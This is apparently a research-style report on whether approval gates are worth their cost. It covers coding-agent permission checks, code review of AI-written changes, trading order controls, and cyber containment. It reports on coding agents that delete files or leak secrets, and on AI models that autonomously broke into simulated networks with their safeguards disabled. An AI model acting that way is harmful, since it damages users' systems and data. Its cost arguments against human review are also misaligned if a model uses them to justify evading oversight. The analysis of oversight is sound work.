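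Using both gates on every action hardly helps. The six extra commands that the testers caught are worth 28 cents per action, which covers the 20 cents of attention and little more than ten seconds of waiting. If the possible loss were $5 million instead, the same six catches would be worth $28 per action, which would easily justify the second check. A careful reviewer would also catch more than the testers did. This fits Anthropic's advice that developers should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

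The assumed risk is very high for ordinary coding. At that risk, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would lose an average of $10,000 a day, and nobody would keep using it. If one action in a million is harmful, the expected loss is 5 cents per action. Human approval then costs 20 cents per action and saves less than one. If a harmful action loses $50,000 and approval involves no waiting, approval breaks even at a risk of about one in 34,000. At one in a million, the classifier would save about 4.5 cents per action. Anthropic no longer charges individual and team users for running it, so their main cost is the work lost to occasional false blocks. If each false block wastes a dollar's worth of work, that adds 0.4 cents per action.

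Asking a person about each action also isn't worth it when the damage is easy to undo, so it makes sense for auto mode to allow edits inside the project without any check.

How often real damage can be undone is less certain. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 31% of the harm was easy to undo, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% was partly or wholly permanent. The permanent share is probably lower in ordinary use, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute. But if the three kinds of harm cost $50, $5,000 and $50,000, the average loss with the reported shares is about $21,500, and permanent cases account for 93% of it. A gate that checked only irreversible actions would then keep nearly all of the benefit, if it could recognise them.

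Zhong and colleagues try to make more actions reversible so that fewer need an approval gate. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, so the user can review a set of finished changes once instead of answering dozens of prompts about commands. It also takes snapshots so that the agent can go back. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes remained in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

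Staging and snapshots can't take back anything that has already left the machine. In 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the agent leaked a secret such as a password or key. YoloFS therefore still prompts the user before the agent gets access to sensitive files. Such leaks can also harm customers or colleagues, an external loss that the developer's own calculations leave out.

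## Software releases: change approval and the review of AI-written code

Permission prompts govern what a coding agent does on a developer's machine. The code it writes affects customers only when the company puts it into production, the live system they use. Software firms argued about approval gates at this step long before AI wrote any of the code, so the evidence on these gates is better than on most others.

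### From a proposed change to production

A developer who has finished a change opens a pull request to merge it into the shared code base. The change usually goes through an automated gate first, where a server builds the program and runs its tests. A colleague then reads the change, comments on it, and approves or rejects it. Some firms also send the change to a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that may meet only once a week. The release may be a staged rollout, with engineers watching for errors at each stage. If something breaks, they can restore the previous version (a rollback) or, as IBM describes, release a small urgent repair outside the normal cycle (a hotfix).

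Review by a colleague and approval by a board are both human approval gates, but a colleague usually knows the code and can ask the author about it the same day, while a board member often has only a summary. Many firms can't drop human approval, because regulators commonly require that someone other than the author approve each change. DORA, a research programme on software delivery that now belongs to Google, argues that a colleague's review can meet this requirement without a board.

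### What approval boards achieve

DORA began in 2015 and surveys people who build and run software. It measures how long a change takes to reach production (lead time), how often a team releases, how quickly it restores service after a failure, and what share of its changes cause a failure. The book *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports that teams needing outside approval did worse on the three measures of speed and no better on the share of changes that cause a failure. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". DORA's current guidance, which draws on its 2019 report, also reports no evidence of lower failure rates with formal outside review.

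The slowdown is plausible. If a board meets once a week and changes are ready at random times, the average change waits three and a half days, even if approval takes only five minutes.

The result on failures is harder to interpret. The survey compares respondents' descriptions of their own teams, so it can't show what would happen if a firm abolished its board. A bank may have set up a board because its old systems kept failing. If it now has the same failure rate as firms with more reliable systems, the board may well be helping. Respondents may also misremember how often their changes fail, and someone who resents the board may overstate the delay.

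*Chapter 7*, a set of reading notes on *Accelerate*, says that teams with peer review and teams with no approval process both performed better than teams that sent every change to an outside body. But this doesn't show that no review is as safe as peer review, since faster teams score better on three of the four performance measures.

A separate survey by the analyst firm Forrester partly supports DORA. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with fewer failures or better availability, but that effective change management as a whole had some of the survey's strongest correlations with availability. Together, the two surveys are stronger evidence against sending every change to a board than against having approval gates at all.

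Boards also seem to reject very little. The UK's financial regulator studied about a million changes at financial firms and found that boards approved over 90% of the major ones, according to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). Some firms rejected none in 2019. As with permission prompts, a high approval rate may only mean that most requests were harmless. But a board that rejects nothing all year can prevent failures only indirectly, for example by making teams prepare more carefully for its questions.

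DORA also argues that boards can make failures worse, because teams that wait for approval save up changes and release them in large batches. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, 1% of releases fail when the team releases every change separately, and 18% fail when it releases 20 at a time (1 − 0.99^20). The number of faulty changes is the same, so part of the higher failure rate comes from counting releases instead of changes. But the repair does get harder, because engineers must find the fault among 20 changes, and a rollback also removes the 19 good ones.

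### What happened when AI doubled the number of changes

DORA's 2025 report put AI adoption in software development at 90%. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewers cope with the extra code at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

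| | Before the target | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. AI probably didn't cause all of that increase, because developers chose when to adopt it and the whole company was changing too. After comparing each developer's output before and after adoption and adjusting for company-wide changes, He and colleagues put the increase at a factor of about 1.46. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

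Total volume rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review. If the review shares and the volume figures start from about the same period, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and the number that received a human comment rose by about two-thirds. People therefore did more detailed review in total, but it covered a smaller share of the changes.

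Human review slowed down. Before the surge, 90% of changes that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first edit. That time rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other changes of similar size. Output still doubled, because developers could start on something else while they waited.

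But the company might have done much worse if it had insisted on detailed human review. To keep commenting on 39% of changes at the new volume, human reviewers would have had to comment on nearly twice as many as they did. They had little spare capacity, so the company removed the human gate from many changes, much as critics of gates would predict.

There was no sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than expected from how busy they were.

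But these measures could easily miss the effect of less human review. If a human reviewer catches half of the serious faults in the changes they review, then reducing the share of changes with human review from 89% to 68% raises the share of faults that escape human review from about 56% to 66%, an increase of less than a fifth. AI reviewers might have caught some of those. Engineers also reverse only the faults they notice, so a security hole that nobody has found yet doesn't show up in the figures. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

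In open-source projects, by contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents merged faster on average than those from people, perhaps because they were narrower in scope. They may also merge faster because they get little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the author. Reviewers may also be saying less about the changes they do look at. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per line of code declined across 332 continuously active code repositories.

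### Why more code has led to few extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, and compared their output. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But releases rose only 30%, according to MIT Sloan.

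Review is an obvious suspect, since people still have to check what the agents write. Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks more generally. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one makes up for very little of the other. In the standard formula for such cases, with equal weight on each and both starting at 1,

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

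If AI work rises to 2.8, matching the 180% gain in commits, and human work stays at 1, output rises by 24%. With unlimited AI work, it rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the calculation shows how a large gain in coding can produce a small gain in releases. Human work in this formula includes deciding what to build, designing it, testing it and preparing the release, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the bottleneck is review.

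Much of the gain seems to disappear before review begins. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports from the same research that lines of code rose by 741% but pull requests by only 65%, and it puts the gain in releases at 20% instead of 30%. The gain shrinks from 180% for commits to 65% for pull requests before anyone has a proposal to review. Developers may abandon some changes or make many small commits for a single pull request.

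If review caused the entire remaining drop, from 65% more pull requests to 20% or 30% more releases, a rival that abolished review would make about 27% to 38% more releases than a team that kept it. The true advantage is probably smaller, because other work also comes between a pull request and a release. Teams may also put more changes into each release, so a team that releases every Friday could ship twice as much without releasing more often.

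Customer demand is another limit. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total usage. Those apps had already passed any review, so slow review can't explain why people didn't use them. Review is therefore only one possible explanation for the gap between code and releases, and it can't explain the gap for developers who work without a reviewer. It is a more plausible explanation at companies like the one He and colleagues studied, where the queue for detailed review slowed.

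### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. The *Financial Times* reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The newspaper also reported that a new rule would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted changes (cited in Techzine, *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*).

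Amazon denied the report that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

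Amazon seems to have planned to slow some releases. Roytburg cites CNBC's account of internal documents in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary programme covering about 335 important systems. Its checks may have applied to every change in those systems, whether or not AI had helped, which would make the programme compatible with Amazon's denial. The reports of a specific rule for junior staff remain disputed.

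No one has published a measurement of what the extra checks achieved. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* relays *The Register*'s complaint that Amazon had released no data that would let outsiders analyse the causes of the incidents. Even a sharp fall in outages afterwards would be weak evidence that the checks worked. If severe incidents happened at random and averaged one a week, a week with four or more would come about once a year by chance, and the next week would probably have fewer whatever managers did. A fair test would compare incidents per change, and the time each change took, in systems with and without the new checks.

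Senior sign-off was also a doubtful remedy for the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool. A senior engineer might have recognised the outdated advice, but Amazon says the damage was so large because its systems let one mistake spread. Limiting how much a single action can affect would therefore have helped even if the reviewer had missed the outdated advice.

Sign-off would also take up senior reviewers' scarce time. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and some engineers told the *Financial Times* that they were handling more urgent incidents as a result, which Amazon disputes. If senior reviewers are already near capacity, extra requests could turn a short check into a long wait. Amazon wants its engineers to use more AI. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, urges them to make it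 part of their daily work but warns that counts of code changes and reviews are deeply flawed measures of success.

### When it is better to undo a change than to approve it

Approval before release is worth less when a fault does little damage before engineers remove it. A hypothetical website loses $1,000 a minute when it fails completely, and one change in 50 causes such a failure. Engineers need 30 minutes to notice the failure and five to roll back the change. If every user gets the change at once, a failure costs $35,000, or an average of $700 per change. If only 1% of users get it, a failure costs $350, or an average of $7 per change.

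Now add a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each change, at a cost of $30, and catches half the failures. Without staging, the review saves $350 per change and is an excellent investment. With staging, it saves $3.50 and loses money even before any cost of delay. (Review has other uses, such as teaching colleagues how the code works, which this sum leaves out.)

The example assumes that engineers notice the fault just as quickly when only 1% of users have it, but they may well take longer. If they took five hours, the failure would cost $3,050 and the review would save about $30 per change, almost exactly what the review costs. A quick rollback therefore depends on good monitoring, which is why DORA recommends automated tests and monitoring alongside peer review. Small changes also help, because engineers can tell which one caused the fault and remove it without losing much else.

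Rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo everything the new code did. If a change deletes customer records, the previous version won't bring them back. A backup might, but restoring last night's copy can lose today's orders. If a change publishes a password or an access key, engineers can revoke and replace it, but they can't recall data that an intruder has already copied. Payments and emails are also hard to take back once sent.

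Other faults cause damage before anyone knows to reverse the release. An error in monthly billing may not appear until long after the staged rollout has ended, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years because the program otherwise works normally. A faulty update may also disable the machines that need the repair, as in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage.

For changes like these, approval before release can be worth a long delay. If one change in 10,000 would leak data at a cost of $5 million, a reviewer who catches half of the leaks saves an average of $250 per change. Subtracting the $30 cost of the review leaves $220 to cover the cost of the delay, although much of the $5 million may be a loss to people outside the firm that the firm doesn't count.

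Engineers can sometimes avoid the choice by making a permanent change in two steps. To remove a column from a database, for example, they can first release a version of the program that no longer uses the column, but keep the data. If nothing breaks for a month, they delete the column. The first release is easy to reverse and needs little approval, so the board or a senior engineer only has to review the deletion, which can usually wait a few days.

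## Automated trading: order checks in markets where microseconds count

Stock trading is close to the ideal case for critics of approval gates, because firms compete directly for money and researchers have measured how small a delay decides who gets it. Some orders on a stock exchange become worthless within a ten-thousandth of a second, whereas a software firm can usually wait a few days before it deletes a database column. Yet brokers in the United States must check every order before it reaches an exchange.

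### How a trading race works

An exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell each share. Firms called market makers post many of these offers and earn the spread, the small gap between their buying and selling prices. Suppose a market maker is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when the price of a related share jumps on another exchange, making this one worth £10.02. The market maker rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to buy at the old price. The exchange's computer handles messages about a share one at a time, so one firm wins even if they all saw the news at the same moment and reacted equally fast.

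Ordinary market records show only the winners of a race, because a failed attempt leaves the list of offers unchanged. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the full message traffic between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same offer, at least one succeeded, at least one failed, and the second message came too soon to be a response to the first.

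The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Together, these races lasted 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of trading volume. The winner's lead over the first loser was most often between 5 and 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order.

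The average race earned its winner only about £2, and roughly a fifth of races lost money when valued at prices a second later. But there were so many races that Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total at about £60 million a year in the UK and, by a much rougher extrapolation, $5 billion a year in share trading worldwide. Six firms won 82% of the races.

These figures are more than a decade old. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found gaps of a similar size between transactions in newer data from CME, the American futures exchange. However, CME's public data leave out failed attempts, so they can't show how many of those transactions were races.

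### How long a check can take

The London measurements also show how much time is available for a check.

| Event | Microseconds |
|---|---|
| Most common winning margin | 5–10 |
| Fastest response by a trading firm to news from the exchange | 29 |
| Median winning margin | 46 |
| Median time for the exchange to process a message | about 150 |
| Person pressing a button when a light comes on | about 250,000 |

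Pressing a button without reading anything takes a person more than 5,000 times as long as the median winning margin. A trader who needed human approval for each order would therefore lose every race, however good the reviewer. Staffing the reviews would also be impossible. The London data contain about 51 million messages a day, to and from the exchange. If half of them came from traders and a reviewer could decide 30 an hour, the exchange would need about 100,000 reviewers.

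An automated gate can be fast enough for these markets. The exchange's computers run risk checks on every incoming message and finish them, along with all their other work, within the 150 microseconds. The fastest firm's 29 microseconds include any check it ran before sending its order, but the data don't show whether it ran one.

But even an automated gate is expensive for a firm whose rivals don't have one. If a check delayed the usual winner by 46 microseconds, that firm would lose about half of the races it now wins. At 200 microseconds it would lose about nine in ten. The most successful firm in London won 21% of FTSE 100 races. If it did equally well worldwide, losing half of its wins would cost it about $500 million a year. Few firms can lead in every market, so the true cost would be lower. But it could still easily exceed what the check saves, so a firm deciding alone might well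 skip the check.

The public loses much less from the delay than the firm does, because the stale offer disappears either way and the race mostly decides who profits from it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm must pay for speed or lose to the others, and investors bear the cost through wider spreads. Adding 46 microseconds to every firm's orders would not change which firms win the races.

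### A rule for every broker at once

Before 2011, some US brokers let high-speed trading customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity without going through the broker's checks. Traders called this "naked" access. A broker that insisted on checks risked losing these customers to one that didn't.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms, says that the rule effectively ends naked access. Brokers must have controls designed to stop:

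- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates
- orders that would break other trading regulations.

A broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. It also covers brokers that run an alternative trading system (a trading venue that is not an exchange) and let non-brokers trade there. A customer therefore can't avoid the checks just by moving to a less careful broker.

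A rule that applies to every firm removes the advantage of having no check, but firms can still compete to have the fastest one. When the rule was new, Adam Afshar, head of the trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments, warned in Markets Media that it could create a two-tier market in which brokers traded faster than their customers. His concern was reasonable, because a broker that trades for itself can build the checks into its own system, while a customer's order has to go through another firm's. Before the rule, a typical connection through a broker took 4 to 8 milliseconds, according to an estimate in WatersTechnology's *Aite*. Most of that delay may not have come from checks, but even 4 milliseconds is about 87 times the median winning margin in London.

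Some traders did lose out when the last part of the rule to take effect came into force in November 2011. It made brokers check credit and capital limits before sending on customers' orders. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* found that these checks delayed orders and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market. Market makers then had more time to update their prices, lost less to faster traders, and offered better terms to everyone else.

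So the critics are right that some firms lost races because of the gate. But the market as a whole worked better afterward, even without counting any accidents the checks prevented.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, more than a year after the Market Access Rule first applied, a software fault cost the firm over $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

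The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to different exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without testing whether the function still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, and reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg.

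Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. The exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August, so the staged installation couldn't reveal the mistake.

At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending a group of Knight staff e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

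When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it didn't track how much it had already bought or sold. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which turned on Power Peg there too.

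Several controls could have stopped this, but each was missing or inadequate. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A price limit didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no program blocked further orders when the account exceeded it. Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing at the open, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from.

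Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router in less than a second. The block might have taken several seconds to trigger, since only one server was faulty at first. A limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the position, Knight would then have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million.

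Human approval of the installation, rather than of individual orders, would also have helped. The SEC says that a simple double-check could have found the missed server. If this had taken a second technician an hour and cost $100, it would have been worth doing even if it prevented such a loss only once in 4.6 million installations. It wouldn't have slowed any order, because Knight installed the code over several days.

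The loss left Knight short of the capital regulators require. In July 2013 its parent company combined with GETCO, another trading firm, to form KCG Holdings. Knight's trading also affected outsiders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some people who traded during those 45 minutes got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

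Knight was already subject to the Market Access Rule, so a legal duty to have a gate doesn't guarantee a working one. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and judged them sufficient without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million trading on leftover test data. It fixed that fault but didn't check whether other systems could send bad orders.

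The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first case under the rule, less than 3% of what the accident had cost. For a firm in Knight's position, the main financial reason to have the check was therefore to prevent such a loss, which Knight had badly underestimated.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the amount into the units field instead of the value field, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the bank.

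Citigroup's systems had two kinds of control. A hard block is a limit that a trader can't override. A soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how far the order got:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | $444bn |
| Two hard blocks stopped part of it | $248bn |
| The execution system immediately blocked seven more orders | about $7bn |
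| The rest went to a trading algorithm | $189bn |
| Other automatic controls later suspended 242 orders | $163bn |
| The algorithm sold shares before the trader cancelled | $1.4bn |

The 711 warning messages appeared in a single pop-up that showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning that allowed it. A second pop-up then showed the total value of the remaining basket, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK". Developers who approve commands by reflex have the same problem, but in this case one click was enough to move share prices across Europe.

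The FCA mainly criticised the London desk for having no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. London had a hard limit of $2 billion on each order within a basket, but many orders in this basket passed because the average order was about $1.3 billion. A $10 billion limit on the whole basket would have blocked this one entirely, while still allowing a basket over 170 times as large as the trader intended.

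Citigroup lost $48 million, and it avoided a far bigger loss partly because the algorithm was slow. The algorithm was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. During that time, one European share index fell to just over 4% below its previous close.

The human monitors didn't stop the order. Because of staff leave, the team that normally monitored such orders had handed the job to another desk eight minutes before the error. That desk received 284 information alerts about the basket and escalated none of them. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and it sent its e-mail about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

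The FCA fined Citigroup about £27.8 million, after a 30% discount for settling, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another £33.9 million. Like Knight, Citigroup had been slow to act on earlier warnings. RTÉ quotes the PRA as saying it had sent the bank "repeated supervisory communication" about the need to improve.

### Choosing between hard limits and warnings

One incident can't show how often warnings work, and regulators don't write reports when a trader reads a warning and corrects the order. Unlike hard limits, warnings still let a trader place an unusually large order when necessary. A hard limit low enough to catch most typing errors will also block some genuine trades.

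But the bank can reduce that cost by letting a second person release a blocked order. This delays only orders above the limit, and the delay matters very little when the order isn't part of a race. Citigroup's algorithm had the whole day to sell the basket. A supervisor's review might have delayed the start by five minutes, and the supervisor would very likely have noticed that the bank was about to sell $444 billion of shares.

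When orders must arrive within microseconds, there is no time for a second person to review them or for anyone to read a warning, so a hard limit is the only useful gate before the order goes out. The firm must set the limit beforehand and should review it regularly. Citigroup raised the threshold of one important control when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, then failed to check whether the new level still made sense.

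### Whether serious errors became rarer

The case for the Market Access Rule would be stronger if accidents like Knight's had become less common after 2011, but no study seems to separate the rule's effect on errors from the effects of other changes. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* measured delay and trading conditions, not errors. US exchanges also introduced limits on how far a share price can move within a few minutes, and trading firms had a strong reason to improve their software after seeing what happened to Knight.

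Disasters are too rare for a simple count to settle whether the rule worked. If there was one serious accident every two years on average before the rule, we would expect five in a decade. Even if nothing had improved, there would be a 27% chance of seeing three or fewer, so a fall from five to three would be weak evidence that the rule worked.

Brokers' records of blocked orders would be more useful. If brokers reported how many of those orders were mistakes, how large they were, and how many mistaken orders still got through, regulators could directly estimate the share of mistakes that the checks catch. They could also see how often the limits block genuine trades, which the public record of accidents doesn't show.

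## Cyber defence: containing intruders and shipping updates without waiting

The Market Access Rule slowed every broker at once. No rule can slow a criminal breaking into a company's network, while the defender often needs approval before disconnecting a machine or installing a patch, an update that closes a security flaw.

### How fast intruders move

An intrusion often begins on a single machine, such as an employee's laptop. The intruder steals passwords, uses them to reach other machines, and tries to gain administrator rights over the whole network. A defender who acts early enough can stop this by isolating the first machine, which means cutting its network connections.

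One criminal group often breaks in and hands the access to another, which steals data or encrypts files for ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so there is little left to hand over. The 22-second figure therefore doesn't show how quickly the second group does damage.

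Defenders have more time by other measurements. The security vendor Elastic found that attackers first used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. In November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses language models to run attacks. Some of these intrusions went "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours", according to the alert, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

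There is less evidence on how long defenders take to decide. Florian Roth, a researcher at the security firm Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers by AI agents it was testing and isolated the affected systems within about an hour. Neither example shows how much of the hour went on approval rather than on working out what was happening.

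The table compares that hour with a response of about two minutes, which automatic containment has achieved in one documented case. The comparison assumes that the defender gets an alert as soon as the intruder gets in.

| Intruder's step | Time | Two-minute response | One-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off to a second group (median) | 22 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| First use of stolen credentials (average) | 8 minutes | In time | Too late |
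| Administrator-level access (some ARTEX attacks) | Under 3 hours | In time | Possibly in time |

But alerts rarely come that early. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery, was 14 days in 2025. An hour's wait for approval is 0.3% of that, so in most intrusions approval is a tiny part of the delay. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two test attacks by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. One organisation caught and isolated the first attempt. The other's security team never noticed the intruders, so faster approval wouldn't have helped.

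### What simulated attacks show about AI

AISI builds simulated company networks and lets AI models attack them without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to complete it, in three of ten attempts. By May the model had succeeded in six of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

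AISI then tested models on a harder network, Zero Energy, which took five months to build and has no deliberately planted route to the target. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median successful attack took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

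These attack times still leave room for human approval. If an attack takes 15 hours, a defender who needs an hour to approve isolation can stop it as long as the alert comes within the first 14 hours. But the median time fell by a factor of 2.8 from one model to the next, and two more drops of that size would bring it to about two hours.

For now the low cost may matter more. At $168 each, attacks on 100 networks would cost $16,800. CISA says that AI attack tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but let attackers target more organisations faster. CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, said that one Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. Many victims call in outside specialists, and The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) warns that a surge of attacks could make them hard to get, so a firm that could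 once get help within an hour may have to wait.

The simulated network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI disabled the models' safeguards against carrying out cyberattacks and turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. However, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

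The most important omission for judging approval gates is that no person or AI responded to alerts, although Zero Energy had automatic protection on each machine. The NCSC says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

AI attackers also appear to be better at breaking in than at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws. Help Net Security says that current attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed. A defender facing such an attacker is likely to get an alert but have little time to act on it.

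### Isolating first and asking afterwards

Automatic containment removes the wait for approval. Microsoft describes how its Defender software does this. It combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and applications, and works out which machines and accounts the intruder controls. If it is confident enough, it acts without asking anyone. It can:

- isolate a machine, leaving it connected only to the security services that staff need to investigate
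- make other machines refuse connections from a suspicious machine or account
- disable a user's account.

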